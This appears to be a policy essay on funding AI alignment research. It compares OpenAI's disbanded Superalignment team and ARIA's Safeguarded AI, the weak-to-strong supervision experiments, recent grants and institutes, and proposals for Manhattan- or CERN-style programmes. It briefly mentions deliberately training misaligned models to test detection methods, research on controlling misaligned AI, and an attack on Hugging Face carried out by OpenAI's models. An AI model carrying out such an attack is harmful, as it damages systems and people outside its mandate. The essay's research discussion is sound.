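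Freedom can also change what people study. In the HHMI comparison, an average of 8.5% of the subject keywords on an appointee's later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. The difference is small, and some of it may arise because HHMI scientists published more papers and so used more keywords. Giving scientists freedom can help them explore, but a funder that wants them to work on a particular problem will probably have to cover the cost of switching to it as well as the research.

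### Advice on moonshots

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, held a workshop on what makes very ambitious programmes succeed. In the workshop report, *The Science of Moonshots*, Mohsin (2026) argues that a programme needs both a clear goal and a clear way to reach it. The Human Brain Project had a clear goal but no clear way to reach it. Mohsin also recommends careful governance and a team of researchers inside each programme to study whether it is working.

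This advice is sensible, but the requirement for a clear method is hard to apply in advance, when a solvable technical problem can look like a hopeless one. Mohsin acknowledges that the genome project also lacked the necessary technology at first. The advice on governance is unclear, because Mohsin praises the genome project for sharing ownership among many institutions and DARPA, the American military's research agency, for concentrating authority.

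Mohsin acknowledges that there is little evidence on moonshots specifically, and draws on a few famous cases and research into ordinary science, including work on team size. The article still calls this a strong evidence base, which is too generous given the dispute about teams. The proposal to evaluate programmes from the inside is more convincing. FAS's *Algae as Analogy in an Age of Disruption and Transition Complexity*, from the same workshop, warns that speeding up research without the capacity to evaluate it "will create noise, not progress".

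### Where the comparisons run out

The evidence on ordinary laboratory research is good enough to act on. A funder with many sound proposals should usually support more of them rather than give more to laboratories that are already well funded, provided each grant is large enough for the work. Long, flexible funding is probably worth trying for exceptional scientists, but its value for other scientists is unknown.

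The comparisons don't cover projects that have to be large to work at all. MICrONS, for example, could not have produced a tenth of its result with a tenth of the money because, in the model's terms, nearly all of its cost was fixed. Aagaard and colleagues cite three studies that measured project size by the number of people or partners. Two found diminishing returns and one found no significant effect, but a project can have many partners even if its task doesn't require a large project.

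Papers and citations are also poor measures of what the best large programmes produced. A public genome sequence may account for only a few papers, even if thousands of later studies depend on it. Estimates of economic benefit don't solve this problem. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that such estimates depend heavily on how economists build their models. Fortin and Currie, who favour small grants, do not deny that the Human Genome Project had an impact.

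None of these studies assigned funding at random. Fortin and Currie suggest setting up competing funding systems to see which works best, and a funder that makes hundreds of grants could do this by setting the size and length of each grant by lottery. There are too few megaprojects to test this way. The most useful figure to have before funding one is its fixed cost, which a funder can estimate by asking applicants what the smallest useful version of the project would cost.

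## Two alignment missions: OpenAI's Superalignment team and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

At least two organisations have tried to run alignment research as a mission, with a goal, a plan and someone in charge. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and disbanded it ten months later. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that AI systems can come with mathematical safety guarantees. It is still running, but has a new director and has dropped a large part of its original plan. Both missions are small compared with the genome and brain programmes. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million, roughly a tenth of what the Human Brain Project cost, and Superalignment had about 25 staff when it ended.

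### A deadline of July 2027

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within four years. Developers usually steer models by having people rate the models' work, but people could not reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new team.

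The team did not expect to solve the whole problem itself. It wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of compute to expand that system's work. There were three steps:

1. Train the automated researcher on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the results.
2. Search automatically for bad behaviour, and for signs of trouble inside the model.
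3. Deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that the team's methods catch them.

The third step is the easiest to check, because the researchers would know which models were bad. But passing it would only show that the methods catch faults researchers know how to create. Another difficulty is that people must be able to trust the automated researcher before it has solved alignment. Keeping it at roughly human level would help, since people could still check its work.

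In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. This was a better test than letting the team judge itself, but it applied only at the end. OpenAI gave no dated milestones and said it would share more of its roadmap later, so after one year an outsider could not have told whether the work was on schedule.

### A weak model teaching a strong one

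The team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. In it, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues wanted a way to study the supervision of superhuman AI before any existed, so they used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger model in place of the superhuman system.

The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which showed the best it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap between the two models that the student closed:

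share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, a student based on GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. The researchers then changed the training to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the supervisor. This raised the share recovered to nearly 80%, partly because the student copied fewer mistakes. On chess puzzles, training in stages helped: a small model taught a medium one, which then taught a large one.

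The student did much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, which was predicting which of two answers people would prefer. Companies train chatbots with reward models that make this prediction. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and neither the confidence method nor teaching in stages solved the problem.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than today's models imitate the mistakes of small models. The large models had also learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well, and no such text exists for superhuman abilities. The experiments were therefore a promising start on a research method but far from a solution.

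The weak-to-strong experiments were easy to build on because the measure was clear, no human raters were needed, and OpenAI released code. Other researchers took up the subject. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, derives mathematical limits on how well a student can do, and finds that too much training on a weak supervisor's labels does harm. The original study benefited from being inside a frontier lab, because its models spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute, but follow-up work can use any pair of weak and strong models.

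OpenAI also funded outside research. With Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, it offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, plus $150,000 fellowships for graduate students, according to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Grant holders had to send OpenAI a short email every quarter and make their results public. OpenAI was therefore running a small distributed programme, with very light supervision, alongside its central mission.

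### The missing compute

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. The team got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

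One of these people said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. At 5% a year, the team would have received only about 4% by the time it closed, so OpenAI did not necessarily break its promise just because the team never got near 20%. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because a team with a large reserved share should not have had to ask for more so often, or been turned down.

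A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This figure is also hard to compare with the promise, which was for a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had since doubled, 5% of the old total would be 2.5% of the new one. The team still seems to have received less than even a lenient reading of the promise required, but the shortfall may be smaller than comparing 1% with 20% suggests.

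The team also lost its most powerful supporter. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get compute for it. Five sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board dispute, while another said it had existed from the start.

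In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". Kahn's other sources were anonymous, but Leike's statement supports the core of their account.

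OpenAI described the change differently. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, said safety work should rely on rigorous testing of each new model and a tight feedback loop between research and results. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. There is a reasonable case for this, since researchers who work alongside the people building a model can find its faults earlier. But testing the next model does not replace a programme meant for systems that nobody has built yet.

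American senators then asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% pledge. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that it would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, as promised. It added that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI said many teams would contribute, but also called the new team its main bet in basic research. Since "safety research" can include much of the testing a company does before any product launch, a company-wide pledge is far easier to meet and harder for outsiders to check.

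By 2026 OpenAI was dividing alignment research between its own staff and outsiders. It argued that frontier labs are well placed to do work that needs leading models and a lot of compute, and it supported independent research through a grant to the Alignment Project. The Superalignment team's deadline of July 2027 is seven months away, but the team has not existed for two and a half years.

### Proof instead of testing

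David Dalrymple, a software engineer whom ARIA appointed as programme director, came up with the idea for Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from a weakness of ordinary safety tests, which try a model in a limited set of situations. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those tested.

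Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every situation in a defined set. If *I* is the set of plausible starting conditions and *p* is an acceptable risk, the claim to prove is:

for every *C* in *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome starting from *C* is at most *p*

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes the three parts such a guarantee needs. The first is a world model. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, this would describe mathematically how power stations, lines and demand behave. The second is a safety specification, which defines what must not happen. In one example from Dalrymple's plan, the AI may have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The third is a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

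Powerful AI can do the hard task of finding the proof, and nobody has to trust that AI because a small, simple program can check each step. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper because an AI system would go into use only after passing the check.

The weak point is the world model. If it leaves out ice on the power lines, a correct proof does not cover failures caused by ice. Dalrymple planned for human experts to audit the models, and for software to monitor the real system for signs that it was behaving differently from the model. He also limited the first applications to systems that scientists already understand and can measure. This was sensible, but even complete success with a power grid would not show how to write a world model for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

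The programme had three technical areas, which ARIA has since renamed and renumbered.

| Area | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models and specifications, a proof checker and software for human experts | Continues, with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | One organisation to train AI for modelling, proof-finding and safe control | Cancelled |
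| Applications | Two to four full teams in fields such as energy, supply chains or clinical trials | Early projects run to their planned end; new money goes to cybersecurity |

Each area had its own test of success. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists developing the tools largely by how much they built on each other's work. This is a weak test, because researchers can use each other's results without producing anything useful. The test for machine learning was better, because teams working on applications, rather than the developers, would write the benchmarks. For applications, the aim was for an organisation to use the system in practice.

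The work was less rigid than the plan suggests. Theorists could change problems every few months, or even every month. Dalrymple set the direction but did not expect to know in advance which mathematical questions would matter.

### Two changes of course

The machine-learning area was the most centralised part of the programme. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered £18 million, almost a third of the total budget, to a single organisation. That organisation would need tight security and a board responsible for ensuring that its technology served the public. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and let others apply too. The deadline was 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025).

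Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Frontier AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed, as Dalrymple recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

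The reasoning is persuasive for finding proofs. In one 2025 benchmark, general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another, and companies have commercial reasons to improve these results. The reasoning is less convincing for training AI controllers with safety guarantees, which was also part of the cancelled work. Few customers ask for such controllers yet, so companies may not develop them without public money.

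In early 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of applications in fields such as energy. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and that events had disproved this. A gatekeeper protects only those who choose to use one, so if anyone can obtain a powerful model without one, it becomes more urgent to defend the systems the model might attack.

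Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. The new plan, published in May 2026, says international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the end date as late 2027.

The cybersecurity work has the clearest milestones in either mission. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20 million for three to six teams to build important software with proofs that it is secure, and for a separate team to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build, one to attack, and one to review the result and choose a harder target with ARIA's approval. Software with a correct proof can still be unsafe if the specification overlooks a method of attack, so the independent attackers test for gaps that the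 proof checker cannot detect.

The programme also had a known method to speed up. Programmers had already proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, but it took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. Like the genome project, this part of the programme aims to make a slow process much cheaper.

Projects were due to start in September 2026, which would leave time for about eight cycles. But in November ARIA was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to name the successful teams "in the coming months", so there are no public results yet.

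### Who could withdraw the resources

In both missions, a few senior people inside the organisation could quickly take away resources. At OpenAI, the leaders who had made the compute pledge also decided each quarter how much the team received, and the company's products needed the same chips. The team had no contract to enforce and no second funder, whereas the genome project's partners each had their own money.

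ARIA's decision was just as abrupt, and everyone Dalrymple names as taking part in it worked for the agency. Applicants had spent months on proposals for a grant that ARIA then cancelled. But ARIA had not yet awarded the money, and it kept its existing contracts and explained where the £18 million would go. Outsiders can check most of that, but nobody outside OpenAI can check a share of compute that has no agreed unit or timetable.

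Dalrymple also cancelled a central part of his own plan, which mission leaders rarely do. Henry Markram, by contrast, kept to his plan for a simulated brain until other scientists revolted. It probably helped that Dalrymple's superiors were willing to stop and that no large organisation yet depended on the grant.

In both programmes, the work that lasted was work other people could use without accepting the original plan. Superalignment left a research method, public code and a group of outside grant holders. Safeguarded AI still has its tools, which are open source by default. According to its 2024 plan, success in any one of the three areas would make the programme worthwhile, so a good set of tools would meet its lowest standard. The more ambitious goal was to show that a powerful AI system could run something like a power grid under a mathematical guarantee. A secure firewall, which Dalrymple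 suggested in 2025 as a first demonstration, would be useful but would leave that goal almost untested.

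## Grants and institutes for alignment research in 2025 and 2026

Alignment researchers outside the AI companies rely on money from governments, charities and the companies themselves, and the sums are growing fast. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation formerly named Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

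AISI's Alignment Project divided £27 million (about $36 million) among 60 teams, while Coefficient Giving promised $160 million to a single new institute, Resolution. Some of Resolution's founders had run the Alignment Project.

### Sixty grants from a shared fund

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By the time AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, new partners such as OpenAI and Microsoft had added £12 million. Nearly half of that came from OpenAI, which committed $7.5 million (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, 20 February 2026).

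Most grants from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* are between £50,000 and £1 million, and the average is about £450,000 if the whole £27 million fund went to the 60 teams. The project also offers cloud computing, credits for using AI models, advice from an AISI researcher, and private investment for teams that want to sell what they develop. AISI gives a single total for the fund, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, consists of credits.

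UK AISI says seven outside advisers guide the research focus. The topics range from complexity theory and cryptography to game theory and cognitive science. Applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries proposed their own projects within these topics. AISI chose its shortlist based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. Its staff then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before experts reviewed the full proposals. This probably improved the proposals, though advice from one small group may also have made them more alike.

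The winners' projects still vary widely. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of incentives to study how an AI system adapts to its users and what it should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

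LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the seven advisers. Advisers guide the topics, while reviewers and a moderation board judge the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in the award. But AISI did not name the reviewers in its announcement or explain how it handled the overlap. Some overlap is almost unavoidable in a field this small, and AISI could publish the rules for handling it with little effort.

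It is too early to judge the grants by their results. The teams have had ten months at most, and HHMI-funded scientists took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers. Judging will be hard even then, because a theory of incentives and a training method can't be measured in a common unit, as the genome project's output could be measured in base pairs. The best sign of success will probably be that researchers with no stake in a project, especially those who train large models, use its results.

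It is also unclear whether the programme will continue in the same form. In February AISI said applications for another round would open in the summer. By August it was saying on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there, but one possible explanation is that several of the people who ran the first round had left to start Resolution. Their departure may also affect existing grant holders, because AISI's alignment team had offered to support them throughout their projects.

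### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution opened in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it, and its other founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. In its launch post, Resolution said it wanted $100 million to $150 million in initial funding and 40 to 80 staff within two years.

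Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution a grant of up to $160 million, slightly more than Resolution had hoped for. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the news to the week of 10 July and quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, who called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for compute.

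Those conditions concern the research's inputs, so Resolution could hire well, use a lot of compute and receive the full $160 million without discovering anything. NIH, by contrast, made the expansion of human sequencing depend on the results of its 1996 pilots. A comparable test would be hard to write for alignment theory, but Coefficient Giving could have asked for an outside review before it released the second part. The public summary of the terms is only a sentence long, so it may have left out such a request.

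Resolution's founders think the AI companies are too reactive. The companies test a model, find faults and fix them, but this process doesn't explain when the fixes will fail. Resolution is looking for reasons to expect a model that behaves well in tests to behave well on long tasks in the outside world, where people have much less control over what it encounters.

One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training lasts long enough and uses enough data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning systems but not for neural networks, and Resolution is not trying to produce one for them. It plans to prove guarantees under simplified assumptions, then change real training methods to fit those assumptions as closely as possible. How much safety this would provide depends on how close the fit is, which cannot be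 settled by proof.

Resolution is also betting on automation. Like OpenAI's Superalignment team, its founders want AI to do alignment research, but they think theory makes this much more practical. AI can now produce far more ideas and experiments than people can check, so researchers need quick ways to discard the bad ones, such as proofs and experiments that test a theory's predictions. "A proof is worth a thousand experiments," the founders write. They concede that AI is still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove, that some of its mistakes will be very hard to catch, and that automation may not work in time.

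### Why one large institute

Resolution's founders give three reasons for putting so much in one place. The first is that different lines of research can fill each other's gaps. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Game theory may show that the best strategy for both is to be honest, but that result doesn't help if ordinary training never leads them there. Learning theory might show whether training does. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only six chances to make such connections.

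The second reason is security. AI companies may refuse to share their most capable models with an outside group that cannot protect them, and one institute can spread the cost of protection over many projects. Because this cost is fixed, it is a real argument for larger grants. The third reason is that a single large organisation can raise money more easily. That may well be true of donors, but it doesn't show that the research benefits.

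Resolution is less centralised than one might expect from the size of its grant. A handful of research directors will have substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of their own groups, and all of them will report to Irving. The founders say any of their bets could fail and they hope at least one succeeds, but the bets are not independent. All of them rely on theory being useful for real AI systems, and most of the expected benefit depends on automation, so a disappointment in either could damage the whole portfolio.

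The Alignment Project doesn't fully offset this risk. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, single out its support for provable guarantees, which are also Resolution's main interest. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), another new non-profit, also works on formal guarantees, and its founders come from cryptography and other fields. A donor who wants variety should therefore consider the organisations' assumptions as well as their number.

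A large new institute can also weaken the groups around it. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce, that they will compete with other groups for them, and that they do not plan to train beginners. They intend to publish openly by default, recommend smaller groups to donors, and give a small part of the base grant to outside research and shared services. This funding should help, but it also gives Resolution some power over groups that compete with it for staff.

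### Commitments, credits and payments

Coefficient Giving forecasts that it will commit $1 billion in 2026, but it may not pay it all that year because many of its grants run for several years. For example, its staff have recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. Only part of the $1 billion is for alignment research, since it covers technical safety research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which broadly means bringing more people into the subject. Coefficient Giving's commitments have still grown, with $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

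The speed comes partly from lighter checks. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigates it. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute took 12 days. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work. That is a reason to make large grants, because one grant of $160 million takes far less work than 300 grants of $500,000. Large grants are a sensible response to a staff shortage, but this doesn't show that the science is best done in large units.

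The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger donor. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in commitments in the eight months before the article and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

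Much of this funding is unrelated to alignment. The Foundation's first $100 million for the life sciences funded work on preventing and treating disease. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes more than $130 million in further grants that the Foundation was finalising for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Only the category for model safety includes alignment, and Zaremba gives no figure for it.

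Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, pledged computing capacity worth $250 million to British safety research in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The pledge averages $50 million a year for five years, for groups including ones led by Oxford and University College London. The cloud companies that will supply the capacity have yet to agree terms. Compute is valuable to academics, who often have too little of it, but they need other funding for salaries.

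Later that month the British government announced about £600 million for AI, including an extra £120 million for AISI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). AISI tests models as well as funding research, so not all of this will reach alignment researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered up to £200 million of credits for using their models, but these are for biosecurity. The credits appear to be separate from the £600 million, since the government's own items add up to about £620 million without them.

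| Source | Amount | What kind of money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Grants awarded, with computing available | Alignment research |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | Committed, $52 million of it conditional | Alignment theory and experiments |
| Coefficient Giving in 2026, including Resolution | More than $1 billion | Forecast of commitments, many lasting several years | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
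| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Grants being finalised when announced | Four areas, one of them model safety |
| Nvidia | About $50 million a year for five years | Pledge of computing capacity | Safety and security research in Britain |
| British government | £120 million (about $160 million) | Announced budget | All of AISI's work |

The amounts in this table do not add up to total alignment funding, because some cover one year and others several, and they include budgets for other things as well as research grants. Only the first two amounts are entirely for alignment research, and together they come to about $196 million.

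### Compared with the genome project

American consumer prices are roughly 2.75 times as high as in 1988, so the genome project's planned $200 million a year would be about $550 million today. The first round of the Alignment Project is less than 7% of that. Resolution's full grant would have funded the genome project for about three and a half months.

Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are nearly twice the genome project's planned annual budget, but they cover more than alignment research, and some of the money is for later years. This makes it hard to say whether outside alignment research alone has reached the genome project's scale. It probably hasn't, but it is much closer than it was two years ago.

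The growth in alignment funding is more striking than the amount. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, while American genome spending took more than five years to grow that much after the 1988 plan. The genome project used that time to train people, build maps and find out which groups did good work. Alignment funders are trying to do this while they expand, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

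### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving is such a large funder that many groups would struggle without it. It is Resolution's only funder for now, and organisations with several donors often have it among them. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, raised more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving first among the principal supporters. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge a line of research, few other donors could replace the money. Researchers may also avoid proposals they think its staff would dislike, even if nobody there has asked them to.

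Resolution and its funder, Coefficient Giving, both accept part of this. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown some success. Coefficient Giving says that its AI teams hedge across different estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive. In September 2026 it also opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new safety organisations. New organisations would add variety to the field, but if Coefficient Giving funds them too, the field will be no less dependent on it.

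Money from AI companies raises a different problem, because the research may show that their products are unsafe. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's fund, enough for roughly 12 average grants. The company says it has no role in selecting grants. This is a good safeguard for the first round, but it can't protect later rounds, because a company that dislikes the results can stop giving.

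OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also encourages outsiders to complement the company's compute-heavy work by exploring theories that might matter if today's methods stop working. There are good reasons to support such ideas, and OpenAI says it wants outside work whose success doesn't depend on the same assumptions as its own. But if outsiders did only this, each company would be the only one studying its own most powerful models, and those are the models for which independent research matters most.

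The OpenAI Foundation is even less independent. Its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares, and a 1% fall in their value would cost it more than all the grants it has approved in the past eight months. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September 2026, and Zico Kolter, who advises the Alignment Project. The Foundation answers that its holdings serve its mission of making AI benefit everyone, and Zaremba writes that the field needs independent institutions to evaluate models. A clear test of its independence would be whether it gives large, long-term grants to groups that criticise OpenAI.

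Charities with no formal link to the companies may come to depend on them as well. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on their value. Stan's example is Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, and OpenAI brought it in to help investigate an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

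This is a fair warning about the future, but it overstates the present problem. The $40 billion is a projection for all of American philanthropy, and AI safety would get only a share of it. Coefficient Giving was already committing hundreds of millions of dollars before any of the new money arrived. It says the size and timing of that money are unclear, and that it is expanding organisations now partly so that they can use the money well if it comes. If the money comes late or not at all, these organisations may have hired more people than anyone can afford to keep, a problem American brain researchers faced when a temporary fund ran down.

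Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company because they might need to "yell" if they found that alignment was harder than the companies believed. They also think company research has narrowed to too few approaches. But they expect to use AI coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the grant will probably go to the firms that Resolution wants to be free to criticise. Resolution also needs those firms' permission to use unreleased models. More donors would make it less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it would still need that permission.

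## Whether alignment research suits a single large programme

Resolution needs the AI companies' permission to study their unreleased models, and money alone won't change that. Since 2023 several writers have proposed much larger programmes that would give researchers such models and the compute to study them. The best-known proposals take their names from the Manhattan Project and CERN. They would pay for alignment research and also bring the development of advanced AI into one organisation. Funding alignment research and centralising AI development are separate decisions. A government could spend a billion pounds a year on alignment research and leave AI development to competing companies, or merge the developers and spend almost nothing on alignment.

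### What each proposal would centralise

In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes that the US government compel the leading AI companies to join a public-private venture. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do alignment research together. The government would build data centres cut off from outside networks, and companies could carry out the riskiest training runs only there. Academics would get access to the insides of large models.

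Hammond also wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can afford, including ones that may be dangerous, so that researchers can study them years early. This would be AI development with a safety purpose, and Hammond accepts that it might accidentally produce a superintelligence. Hammond's cost estimates are also out of date. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and thought several billion dollars would take the government well ahead of the companies, but the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes private data centres that cost tens of billions.

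Brundage prefers a "CERN for AI", a civilian project in which a growing coalition of countries and companies pool their resources. They would first design secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety research and agree on a plan for going further. Only then would they build AI well beyond human ability and share versions of it with the world. During the safety stage, companies would look for faults in one another's models, and outside scientists would study the best models on site or through special software. Asked whether the project would be a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, Brundage answers, "It could be!" One suggested remedy is to plan in advance how to wind the project down. NIH might have benefited from such a plan for the Protein Structure Initiative.

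Lilian Coral, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (SSIR), takes the genome project as the model instead. Coral wants an international meeting like the one in Bermuda to set rules for releasing language models, money to study the ethical and legal effects, and an open public model for civic institutions. Coral admits that AI, unlike genome sequencing, has no neat endpoint. This too is mainly a plan for developing AI, and Coral complains that the US AI Safety Institute limits itself to safety.

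A large programme could also grow from the bottom up. Astronomers and particle physicists pool their money for instruments that no group can afford alone, then compete to use them. Alignment researchers from different disciplines might similarly start with small collaborations that share data, compute and safe places to test models, then join these together as they prove useful. This would keep a young field open to different ideas, but it would probably be slow, because academics have little reason to organise around AI safety while their careers depend on publishing in their own subjects.

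Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* is the proposal that most resembles the genome project. It asks Congress for $150 million over five years to map the complete wiring of five small mammals' brains. AI models learn from reward signals, much as animals do, but mammals also have circuits deep in the brain that restrain their drives and help them cooperate. A map of these circuits might help developers design better rewards for AI. The five brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a monogamous prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, a species with unusually cooperative colonies. A new organisation with full-time staff would do the work and then close.

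Its early milestones are easy to check. The team would image ten cubic millimetres of tissue in the first year and deliver a whole mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres, by the end of the second. Marblestone and Payne expect mapping a mouse brain to cost about $30 million in the near future, or $60,000 per cubic millimetre, whereas MICrONS spent about $100 million on a single cubic millimetre. New microscopes and cell-labelling methods could explain much of the difference, but Marblestone and Payne may have a stake in the estimate. One co-founded the group that pioneered this kind of organisation, and the other runs one that develops the mapping technology.

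The work after the mapping is more doubtful. In the fourth year, alignment researchers would search the maps for useful circuits at a public hackathon, but nobody yet knows how to turn such a circuit into a training method. The project could therefore meet every milestone and contribute nothing to alignment, although neuroscientists would still have the maps.

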